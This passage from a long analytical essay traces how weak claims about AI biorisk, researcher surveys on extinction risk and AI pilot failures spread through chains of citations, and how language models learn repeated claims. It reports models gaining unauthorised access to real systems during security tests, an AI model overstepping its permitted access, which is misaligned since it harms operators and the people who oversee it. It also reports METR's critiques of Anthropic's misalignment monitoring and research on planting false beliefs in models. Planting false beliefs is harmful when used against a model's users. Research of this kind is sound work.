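| Anthropic, with Claude 3 | Not published | Yes | Minor uplift, significance unclear |

Peppin and colleagues conclude that the language models of the time did not pose an immediate risk. The evidence for this is reasonable but thin. A small study can miss a real effect, and the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in all three studies that had a comparison, so the studies may share faults. The caption of the review's table also slightly overstates the findings by calling the increase non-significant in every study with a comparison, although the table lists the significance in Anthropic's study as unclear. Several of the reviewers worked for Cohere or Mistral, which develop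 language models and have an interest in light regulation, much as the work 1a3orn criticized had a funder with an interest in the opposite result.

GovAI itself later published a more careful treatment of the subject, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025). It estimates that if AI passed a stated threshold, then without further safeguards the chance that an individual or very small group would start an epidemic would rise from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent a year. AI would pass the threshold if a randomised trial found that it enabled an additional 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and if experts judged AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory.

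The higher figure is very uncertain. Righetti's range for it runs from 0.15 to 13 percent, and the lower end equals the central estimate for a world without the extra help. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the work, and their median estimates were 0.1 percent before the threshold and 0.6 percent after it. A summary such as "AI makes an epidemic seven times as likely, GovAI finds" would omit the condition that AI crosses the threshold, which is the part of the claim that researchers can test.

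The largest public test so far took place in the summer of 2025. OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as one of the test's researchers explains in a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Nobody knew whether a beginner with such a model could do the physical laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One could use only the web, and the other could also use leading AI models with some safety filters turned off. Both groups had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus.

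Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) finished the core sequence of tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The team afterwards added an analysis that pools all the tasks. It suggests that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have been a slight handicap or a substantial benefit. Over the weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did.

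Righetti wrote the GovAI report and is a senior author on this trial, so the two sources are not fully independent. The trial could still have come out either way, unlike the 2023 experiment.

The trial's result may already be out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as making the right choices at a planning stage. Only 12 of them then succeeded in the laboratory, so a lack of manual skill looked like the obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used choices that could work, and the others had often been given bad advice by the AI. This raised the success rate for the practical part from 21 percent to as high as 41 percent. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make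 several of these mistakes, but only a new trial can show whether better advice leads to more finished work. SecureBio, which took part in the reanalysis with RAND, also employed two of the researchers behind the 2023 experiment, so it has some stake in the answer.

The evidence for uplift is much stronger on tasks that need only a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the web. The low end of the plausible range was 2.63. Beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The study was small, with 10 people on the written tests and 47 on the programming tasks. The 10 alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order rather than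 a random one. Anthropic similarly reported in 2026 that biologists with doctorates who used its models wrote better plans than those with only the web, but none of the plans was fully workable.

Estimates of how much any of this changes the risk of an actual outbreak still depend on judgement. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a repeat of the 153-person trial found fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would roughly double. Their forecasts moved closer together once they had seen the trial's results and one another's answers, partly because of the new evidence and perhaps partly because they copied one another.

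The 2023 claim has gained only partial support. Controlled studies found no clear uplift from that year's chatbots. The forecast that later models would help beginners has proved correct for computer work but remains unproven for laboratory work. The GovAI paper's footnotes cite none of this evidence and still lead back to a student exercise that had no control group.

### Half of AI researchers and a 10 percent chance

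In 2023, it became common in speeches and articles to claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction. The claim traces back to a survey by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. In the summer of 2022, the project contacted about 4,300 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2021, and 738 of them, about 17 percent, replied.

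Only 162 of those answered the question behind the claim, which was how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent, so half of the 162 gave 10 percent or more.

| Where the claim appeared | Whose view | Probability of what |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 162 researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, from a failure to control AI |
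| "The AI Dilemma", a talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, March 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction, from a failure to control AI |
| *New York Times* essay by Yuval Noah Harari, Harris and Raskin, March 2023 | More than 700 leading academics and company researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, from future AI |
| Common short version | AI researchers | Extinction |

The *New York Times* essay kept the phrase about disempowerment but attached the result to everyone who took the survey. The talk dropped the phrase but did not attach the result to everyone who took the survey. The phrase matters because the survey question also covered a world in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. The answers don't show how much of the 10 percent is for extinction and how much is for disempowerment.

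Nonresponse is a bigger problem for the AI Impacts survey than the sample of 162 that critics emphasized. The survey got no reply from 83 percent of the people it was sent to, and people who think about AI risk may be more or less willing than others to answer a survey about it. AI Impacts assigned its questions to respondents at random, so the small sample makes the estimate less precise but adds no bias. The margin of error on "half" is about 8 percentage points.

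The choice of question also mattered. Other respondents estimated the probability that AI advances *of any kind* would lead to extinction or disempowerment, and their median was 5 percent. This broader question oddly got a lower median, even though failing to control AI is only one way AI could cause these outcomes. A speaker who cited it would have had to say that half of researchers see a 5 percent chance. But on a third question, about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people, 48 percent of a much larger group gave at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome. "About half" was therefore a fair summary of how many respondents were seriously worried.

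In late 2023, a larger survey by the same project collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The median was again 10 percent for the question about control and 5 percent for the broader one. The second survey used the same wording and much the same method, so it confirms that the first result was not a sampling accident, but any fault in the questions would affect both surveys.

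People who answered a narrower question gave lower estimates. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3 percent among AI specialists and 0.38 percent among superforecasters.

These survey answers record what respondents believe, and even when reported accurately, they are weak evidence about the risk of extinction. Writing papers on machine learning does not make someone good at forecasting, and many respondents have probably read the same arguments. The 2023 survey also suggests that their views were unsettled. Respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not give even odds that machines would be able to take over every occupation until 2116, although the two descriptions mean nearly the same thing.

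### When the evidence is private

Anyone can read the questions in those surveys, but Anthropic based its 2023 judgement about biological weapons on tests that no outsider could see, so readers could only decide whether to trust the company. Anthropic has since let outsiders see some of its evidence by publishing redacted reports on the dangers of its models and letting METR review fuller versions.

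Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) presents its case on misalignment, the danger that models act against their developers' intentions, as eight numbered claims, so a reader can follow the structure of the argument even where the evidence is missing. The report also includes a review of the assessment written by Claude, which is not an independent source because it is Anthropic's own model.

METR has criticized Anthropic's arguments about risk in two reviews. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic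 was probably right that the risk from misaligned models had been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so readers of only that version would have been too reassured.

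METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November. Its reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it was relying on its expectations of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

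METR is a discriminating follower in Goldman's terms. It has examined the claims and shown that it will disagree, so its agreement is some evidence for them. An auditor with similar access to UUNET in 1997 could have determined fairly quickly whether the company was counting traffic or capacity.

Preparing for an outside review can also reveal errors. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 records, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. While gathering records for METR in August, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

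The terms of each review determine what METR may publish. In October Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but did neither. However, Jurkovic and colleagues had seen only the company's internal report, not the data behind it. Later that month, 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff now had almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company could not veto their risk analysis.

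Although there was no veto, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for the November assessment, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on withheld evidence. It also added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

So a reader knows roughly where the gaps are, whereas readers of Boston Consulting Group's emissions figure do not. The reader still cannot check whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly, or tell what METR never saw. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine them.

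### Two opposite errors

Believing a claim because many documents cite it is a mistake, and so is rejecting it because the citations are poor. Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 9 that AI will soon help beginners make biological weapons, and raises them to 3 to 9 after seeing a policy paper with a long list of footnotes. If the reader then learns that the footnotes lead to an experiment that would have given the same result whether or not the claim was true, the odds should return to 1 to 9, and only evidence against the claim should lower them further.

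Missing evidence can count against a claim, but only if people have looked for it in a way that would probably have found it. RAND and OpenAI did look for uplift from the models of their time, so their results are a reason to doubt that those models helped much, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the models of 2026 do. 1a3orn did not treat missing evidence as disproof, and described Anthropic's statements as more than zero evidence but too little to base a policy on. The results of Zhang and colleagues contradict any reading of the audit as proof that AI would never help beginners with biology.

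Recent forecasts about AI in general have mostly underestimated it. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, while AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion before August. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he had predicted that AI would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September.

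The leaders of AI companies came closest, and were only slightly too optimistic. Discounting their forecasts because they had something to sell would have given worse results than accepting them, although discounting would have worked well for the forecast that 90 percent of online content would be synthetic. A forecaster's interest in the answer is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it does not show whether the forecast is wrong or in which direction.

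Todd's scoring covers a short period of very fast progress, which makes anyone who always predicts fast progress look more accurate than they are. It also covers measures such as revenue and test scores, and nobody can yet score forecasts of extinction in the same way. More capable models make some dangers more plausible, but a writer who cited Todd as evidence for a 10 percent chance of extinction would be adding another citation that gives the claim little support.

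## What language models learn from repeated claims

AI companies also train language models on millions of policy papers, news stories and encyclopedia entries. People then ask those models about drones, electricity or the dangers of AI.

A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token.

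Suppose the training text contains the words "By 2035, drones will carry" 51 times. Fifty documents copied the founder's forecast and continue with "30 percent". One reports a careful study and continues with "5 percent". If the model gives "30" a probability of p and "5" the rest, its total penalty is

−50 log p − log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p is 50/51, or about 98 percent. The formula doesn't depend on where the fifty documents got their number, so fifty copies of one guess have the same effect as fifty separate studies. Under Bayes' rule, copies made without checking the guess would add no evidence for it.

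The 98 percent figure is correct as a prediction about text, because a document that begins this way probably does continue with "30". It becomes misleading when someone asks the model about drones and takes the answer as a statement about drones. The formula also leaves out that a real model uses the surrounding words and that developers train it further to answer questions accurately. Only experiments can show how much repetition still affects the answers.

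### Repetition during training

Language models learn a claim gradually, through repeated exposure. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes tests on OLMo-7B, an open model. Each exposure to a new fact made the model slightly more likely to complete it correctly, but part of that gain faded as the model trained on other text. Exact duplicates produced larger gains than paraphrases, but those gains faded faster, so both ended at a similar level. A model can therefore retain a claim that recurs in different wording and may lose a correction that appears only once.

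In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) measured how competing true and false claims in training text affect language models. They paired each of 52 well-known facts, such as the capital of France, with a plausible false alternative. They then continued training four small Qwen2.5 models on text that stated the true or false versions in many styles, and varied how much of the text was false.

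| False share of the added text | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, and about 64% at most |

Between a quarter and a third of answers usually matched neither version. Among the rest, the share of false answers roughly followed the share of false text, as the formula would suggest. It was around 10 percent at the lowest level of false text and a little over 40 percent when half the text was false. The paper's abstract reports over 55 percent false answers when anywhere from 50 to 100 percent of the text is false, which is well above the paper's own results for 50 percent.

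The added text contained only these facts, so they were far more concentrated than any claim is on the web. When every version was false, the most extreme case, the models' preferences began to shift after about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

In a newer experiment, ignoring repeated reports made little difference to how many lies a model absorbed. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) simulated a stream of news in which each lie appeared once and then in ten copies. A small model that trained on every report absorbed 86 percent of the lies about invented people. A model that accepted each claim only at its first report absorbed 83 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. This doesn't show that one appearance is enough, because the system also stored accepted claims and replayed some of them during later training. A claim that it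 accepted once could therefore still come up many times.

### Why removing duplicates is not enough

Developers usually delete duplicate text before training, because this saves computing time and tends to produce better models. One common method deletes any passage of 50 or more tokens that also appears elsewhere. Another splits whole documents into short, overlapping runs of words. If two documents share a high fraction of all the distinct runs they contain between them, the developer keeps only one.

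Neither method would detect many copies of the drone forecast. The sentence in the agency report is about 20 words long, so it would fall below the 50-token minimum even if a thousand reports repeated it word for word. Those reports would differ in everything else, so comparing whole documents would find almost no overlap.

These methods fail on reworded text even when the whole text is a copy. Metales and colleagues edited 200 news articles the way newspapers trim agency stories, and their software linked 92 percent of the results to the originals. They then had three language models rewrite the same articles, and the software linked none of the rewrites. Even at the 92 percent rate, the software has a 57 percent chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) of missing at least one of ten trimmed copies, if it misses each one independently.

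A more successful test checks how many of the names, numbers and quotations in a report are missing from an earlier one. It caught 91 percent of the rewrites by one model and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it caught only 17 percent of the pairs in which journalists had worked from the same source, because journalists, like policy analysts, usually add names and figures of their own. The test also cannot distinguish "the minister confirmed" from "the minister denied", so a developer who relied on it might delete a correction as a copy of the claim it corrects.

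Near-copies that remain in the training data reinforce one another. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) hid 100-token passages in books, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books, and tested how well they could identify the passages it had seen from its predictions. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection.

| What the training text contained | Detection score |
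|---|---|
| The passage once | 0.59 |
| Ten versions, with about a third of the tokens changed | 0.68 |
| Ten versions, with four tokens changed | 0.87 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |

Four changes, spread evenly through the passage, would be enough to get past the 50-token rule. The test measures how well a model remembers wording, which is different from its tendency to treat a statement as true. To measure that tendency, researchers have had to plant claims and question the models afterwards.

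### Planting a false claim

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false claims, normally one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. For each claim, another model wrote 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles, academic papers and textbook chapters. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama on the result. Safety researchers use this technique to put models into situations that would be impossible to stage in reality. It resembles a very intense citation chain, because many documents repeat a claim without evidence.

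A model can repeat a sentence without relying on it, so researchers used three kinds of test for what they call belief. One false claim they tested was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

1. *Use.* They gave the model tasks that depend on the claim only indirectly, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
2. *Resistance.* They told the model that its recent training had included something false, asked it to find the error in a text, or had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.
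3. *Internal signals.* They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate true statements from false ones using the numbers inside the model, and then applied it to the planted claim.

| Kind of claim | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Held up, and the strictest probe caught none |
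| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Held up, and the strictest probe missed three of five |
| Technical detail | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held up, but the strictest probe caught it |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Often gave way when challenged, and the strictest probe caught it |

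The strictest probe used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The probe could also have been detecting quirks of machine-written documents, so its results don't prove that the model disbelieved the claims.

When the researchers had a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, think for longer about planted claims, its answers hardly changed. In one case its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still answered 450°F. By contrast, the model often abandoned claims when challenged if the researchers had put them only in its instructions, without any training.

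Speculative forecasts resemble the top row of the table, where false claims were easiest to plant. They usually sound plausible, and they concern events after the training data ends, so the data contains no outcome that contradicts them. But planting succeeded in that row partly because of which claims were chosen. The real events were surprising, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, so the model already assigned a high probability to the false claim that nothing had happened.

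Models typically needed between 2,000 and 10,000 planted documents to learn a claim. Most speculative claims never appear in that many documents. Even when they do, those documents are a tiny fraction of a model's training data, whereas the planted documents were half the text in a final round of training. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, a wider range of documents made little difference to direct answers, but the model used the claim much more in indirect reasoning. A forecast that moves from a speech to a think-tank paper, a hearing and an encyclopedia gains this variety without anyone planning it.

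In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that after training of this kind on a single false claim, a small model became worse at telling real people and places from invented ones. Some of its apparent belief in the claim may therefore come from a general loss of that ability. The researchers also trained one model on documents about thousands of false claims, with the claim stated in a marked place at the start of each document. The model then went along with 86 percent of new claims in that place on simple questions, up from 9 percent before training. In some answers it made up authorities to support the claim and dismissed the truth as outdated. If someone asked such a model for evidence, it could cite invented sources to support a false claim.

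### Denials and reliable sources

Many documents cite a claim to dispute it, and a model might learn the claim without the denial. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested this in a side experiment, training a model on statements that a made-up name is, or is not, a particular historical figure. "Is" statements had more effect than "is not" statements when the model was asked directly whom the name meant, but not when it was asked about details, such as the country where the person lived. The model had 2.8 billion parameters and the sentences were artificial, so this is only weak evidence that models can miss a denial when they reason indirectly.

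In the main experiment, each made-up name came with a definition, such as a statement that "xyz" means Cleopatra. Each definition started with one of two random strings of letters, which stood in for sources. Definitions with one string always agreed with the other training data, and those with the other string never did. The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with the same two strings and nothing to check them against. The model relied more on the new definitions that carried the reliable string, so it had learned how much to rely on each source.

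The effect was small but statistically clear, and it grew with model size. When the definitions carrying a string were true 95 percent of the time, the model made more use of the false ones among them than of true definitions from the unreliable source, which is a small-scale form of citation laundering. The researchers have no settled explanation for the effect, and in one test a string the model had never seen before did better than the reliable one.

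Slocum and colleagues found nothing similar in more natural text. Attributing the claim in their planted documents to well-known institutions, invented ones or nobody in particular made no difference, although replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the effect on some tests. The two results are compatible because the model could learn how reliable each random string had been, whereas the planted documents all supported the same claim, so there was no conflict that a source's reputation could help resolve.

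Language models consider a source's reputation when sources in a prompt conflict, but repetition can outweigh it. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 open models pairs of contradictory tables about fictional people, buildings and events. Most of the models preferred government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media users. But when the researchers showed a social media user's table twice and the government's once, all 13 favoured the repeated version. When a single table was credited to two different users, the models stayed with the government. The models were responding to repeated text more than to the number of people behind it, and a careful reader should do nearly the opposite. An instruction to ignore repetition helped but was usually not enough. Extra training reduced the problem by up to 79 percent in one small model.

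Metales and colleagues also asked models to judge claims about invented people and varied the news reports that came with each claim. The table shows how often the models accepted false claims.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
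| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

A model that used the note correctly would treat three labelled copies as one report, so the last column should match the first. The note had no effect on the two smallest models. It led Gemini 2.5 Pro to reject every claim, including the true ones, so the model seems to have treated the note as a warning rather than as information about the number of sources. All four models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026, which may do better.

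An impressive attribution can also make a language model more likely to accept a claim without repetition. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models adopted a false answer far more often when the prompt credited it to a credible-looking source, such as an expert, than when the prompt presented it as the user's belief. A forecast introduced with "experts project" would have this advantage even if the expert sold the technology in question.

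### Hedges that disappear in rewriting

Models also write summaries, and officials increasingly read these instead of the full reports. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 percent of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, though all ten date from early 2025 or before.

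Human writers also generalise too far. This was the most common minor error that Hui and colleagues found in British policy documents. But they counted errors per statement, and a summary contains many statements, so comparing the two rates can't establish whether people or models are more careful.

Small losses build up when one model's output becomes the next one's input. Suppose each rewrite has a 10 percent chance of dropping a "may". After five rewrites, 41 percent of the texts will have lost it, and after ten, 65 percent. If each rewrite also has a 2 percent chance of adding a "may" to a text without one, the share of texts with the hedge will eventually settle at 2/(2 + 10), or about 17 percent, regardless of how many started with it. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, call such an end point an attractor. They passed texts along chains of models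 to study how a bias too small to notice in one output can shift the content towards an attractor.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) finds that certainty rises over five successive rewrites of news and medical texts. Scores for similarity of meaning stayed high throughout, so someone who relied on them to check the rewrites would have missed the change. Shortening explains only part of the rise, because certainty also shifted in rewrites of about the same length as the original. The medical texts, which were chest X-ray reports, had more hedging to lose, with 4.84 words such as "may" or "suggest" per 100 words, against 1.54 in the news texts. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) recommends that automatic checks catch a change in the strength of a claim however the surrounding text is phrased.

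Instructions strongly affect how much language models distort a claim as they repeat it. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mostly used chains of translations, found that some distortion was unavoidable but that stricter prompts and less random word choice reduced it. This sensitivity to instructions can also mislead researchers. In one experiment, a message passed through 15 models with little change, but *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) points out that every model had been told to be as accurate as possible. It repeated the experiment without that instruction and concluded that the prompt had produced the accuracy. An official who asks for "a punchy one-page summary" gives nearly the opposite instruction.

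### Training on stories about dangerous AI

Forecasts about AI can be self-fulfilling in a way that forecasts about drones cannot, because AI forecasts become training data for the systems they describe. If thousands of documents predict that AI systems will deceive people, a model trained to continue those documents might learn that AI systems deceive people.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Each version trained on about 550 billion tokens, and the versions differed mainly in what their training text contained about AI. The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with two options, one of them harmful but useful for gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The situations were based on articles and textbooks about AI safety. The extra documents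 in the last two rows of the table made up about 1 percent of the training text and described situations like those in the article questions, but none matched the textbook questions.

| Training text | Harmful choices, article questions | Harmful choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, with most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
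| Ordinary text plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Writing about AI led the models to make worse choices, but there is only modest evidence that warnings were the cause. Adding millions of documents about misbehaving AI increased bad choices by only 6 points on questions that matched the documents, and had no effect on other questions. Removing writing about AI had a larger effect, but the filter also removed science fiction and general discussion of AI, so nobody can tell which kind of writing mattered.

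The harm also did not last. After all four versions had the same further training as chat assistants, the one trained on text about misbehaving AI made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The benefit of the good examples persisted through this training, and when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on them made harmful choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text.

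There are several reasons for caution. Each training run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, so the researchers trained each version only once and couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance. The models were tested on choosing between two written options, which is very different from acting over hours with real tools. The later training also left out methods that leading companies now use, including reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which might strengthen or erase the effect. The model with the good examples lost about 4 points on average in general ability tests.

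The results give writers little reason to avoid discussing AI risk. Many of the helpful documents discussed the danger openly, describing an AI that considered a harmful action and decided against it. The results also suggest that a model that learns about a rejected idea can learn that it was rejected, at least when thousands of documents explain why.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

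No published study appears to have trained a model on the documents of a real policy citation chain. The closest is the simulated news stream, but it used one-sentence claims and didn't compare training on copies with training on an equal number of independent reports. Planted documents also partly resemble a citation chain, but they have no root source and don't cite one another.

A direct test would start with perhaps a hundred real citation chains, traced by hand, whose documents were all published after the model's training data ended. For each chain, researchers would train separate copies of the model on different sets of documents.

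| Training documents | If the model counts documents | If the model counts sources |
|---|---|---|
| The root source, once | Weak support | Weak support |
| The root source, fifty times | Strong support | Weak support |
| The root source and 49 documents that rely on it | Strong support | Weak support |
| Fifty independent reports | Strong support | Strong support |

The researchers would have to write the independent reports themselves, since real ones rarely exist for a speculative claim. The reports would have to match the chain in length, style and variety, because variety alone makes a claim spread further into a model's reasoning. The second row is there because a model may forget a document it sees only once, which could look like good judgement. Further versions could restore the lost hedges, add a published correction, or attribute the same words to a blog instead of a ministry.

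The most important measurement would be whether a model can recall a claim without endorsing it. A well-trained model should be able to report that a drone founder forecast 30 percent, and that an agency and a committee repeated the figure, without giving it as its own estimate. Researchers could ask the model for both the founder's forecast and its own estimate, then use the indirect tasks of Slocum and colleagues to see which number it uses when planning a city's airspace. Half of the claims should be true, so that a model that rejects every claim doesn't score well.

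A university with a modest budget could run the test on an existing open model, since Tice and colleagues got much of their effect by adding documents only in the last 1 percent of training. It would probably spend more on the tracing than on the computing.

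## How to check a chain of citations, by hand and by machine

Someone who doubts a single number has only one citation chain to trace, so the check doesn't have to become a research project. The order of the steps matters because a checker who starts by looking for better evidence can easily end up testing a different claim from the one in the document.

1. Copy the claim word for word, including the number, what it is a share of, the date and every hedge.
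2. Open the document it cites and read the passage around the number, since the same number may appear there with another meaning.
3. Write down what changed between the two wordings. Common changes are a lost "may", a wider population, a different unit, a later date or a more impressive source.
4. Repeat this with whatever that document cites, back to the root source.
5. Count root sources instead of documents. If two documents share an odd mistake, they probably share a source, even if neither cites the other.
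6. Judge the evidence in the root source: who measured what, in how many cases, how they chose those cases, and whether they had something to sell.
7. Look for later tests of the claim.
8. Rewrite the claim at the strength the evidence supports.

The search for the root source can stop at a document that contains original observations or reasoning. It has to stop at a dead-end citation, a loop back to a document already opened, or evidence that a company keeps private. In those cases, the checker records where the trail ended, and the claim is unsupported but not refuted. A checker can stop earlier if no plausible answer would change the decision. For example, a city that would set aside one landing site whether drones carry 3 percent of parcels or 30 percent doesn't need to find the founder's talk. About one in six quotations in medical papers is wrong in some way, so nobody with a deadline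 can fix them all, and it makes sense to start with the few claims on which a recommendation depends.

### The claim that 95 percent of AI pilots fail

In August 2025 many news outlets reported that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, according to MIT. The best published critique is a 2026 video by Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group that treats advanced AI as one of the world's most pressing problems. Wiblin says that *Forbes*, Axios, *The Hill* and *Harvard Business Review* repeated the number, and that it contributed to a fall in technology shares. The effect on shares is hard to establish, because share prices move for many reasons.

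The claim spread through *MIT report* (Estrada, 2025), a newsletter that the business magazine *Fortune* published on August 18. According to its headline, 95 percent of generative AI pilots at companies are "failing". Estrada had interviewed Aditya Challapally, lead author of the report behind the claim, and wrote that the research included 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees.

The report itself is *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), from NANDA, an MIT project that builds infrastructure for AI agents. It lists interviews with 52 organisations, 153 survey responses collected at four conferences, and a review of more than 300 public AI projects. Wiblin found that the link to the report led to a form asking for personal details and a reason for wanting it. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'*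 (2025) quotes the report word for word, so at least one reporter had the text by August 19. The law firm Webber Wentzel now hosts a full copy.

Estrada's sample sizes are wrong, but the errors help trace the citations. Tech.co's *MIT Finds 95% of Enterprise AI Pilots Fail to Boost Revenues* gives the same figures, 150 interviews and 350 employees, so it almost certainly took them from Estrada, or from Estrada's source, and not from the report.

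The wording kept changing. A second Fortune article (2025), published a day after the first, applied the 95 percent to organisations instead of pilots. A day later, *Nearly 95% of Companies Saw Zero Return on In-House AI Investments* (Shibu, 2025) applied it to in-house projects at American businesses. The report doesn't limit the figure to American businesses or to in-house projects, and it counts tools that companies bought as well as tools they built.

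| Where | Number | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Report, chart on page 6 | 5% "successfully implemented" a specialised AI tool | Organisations |
| Report, page 3 | 95% "are getting zero return" | Organisations |
| Report, page 3 | 5% "are extracting millions in value" | AI pilots |
| Report, page 7 | "95% failure rate" | Enterprise AI solutions |
| Estrada, August 18 | 95% "are failing" | Generative AI pilots |
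| Fortune, August 19 | 95% report zero impact on profit and loss | Organisations |
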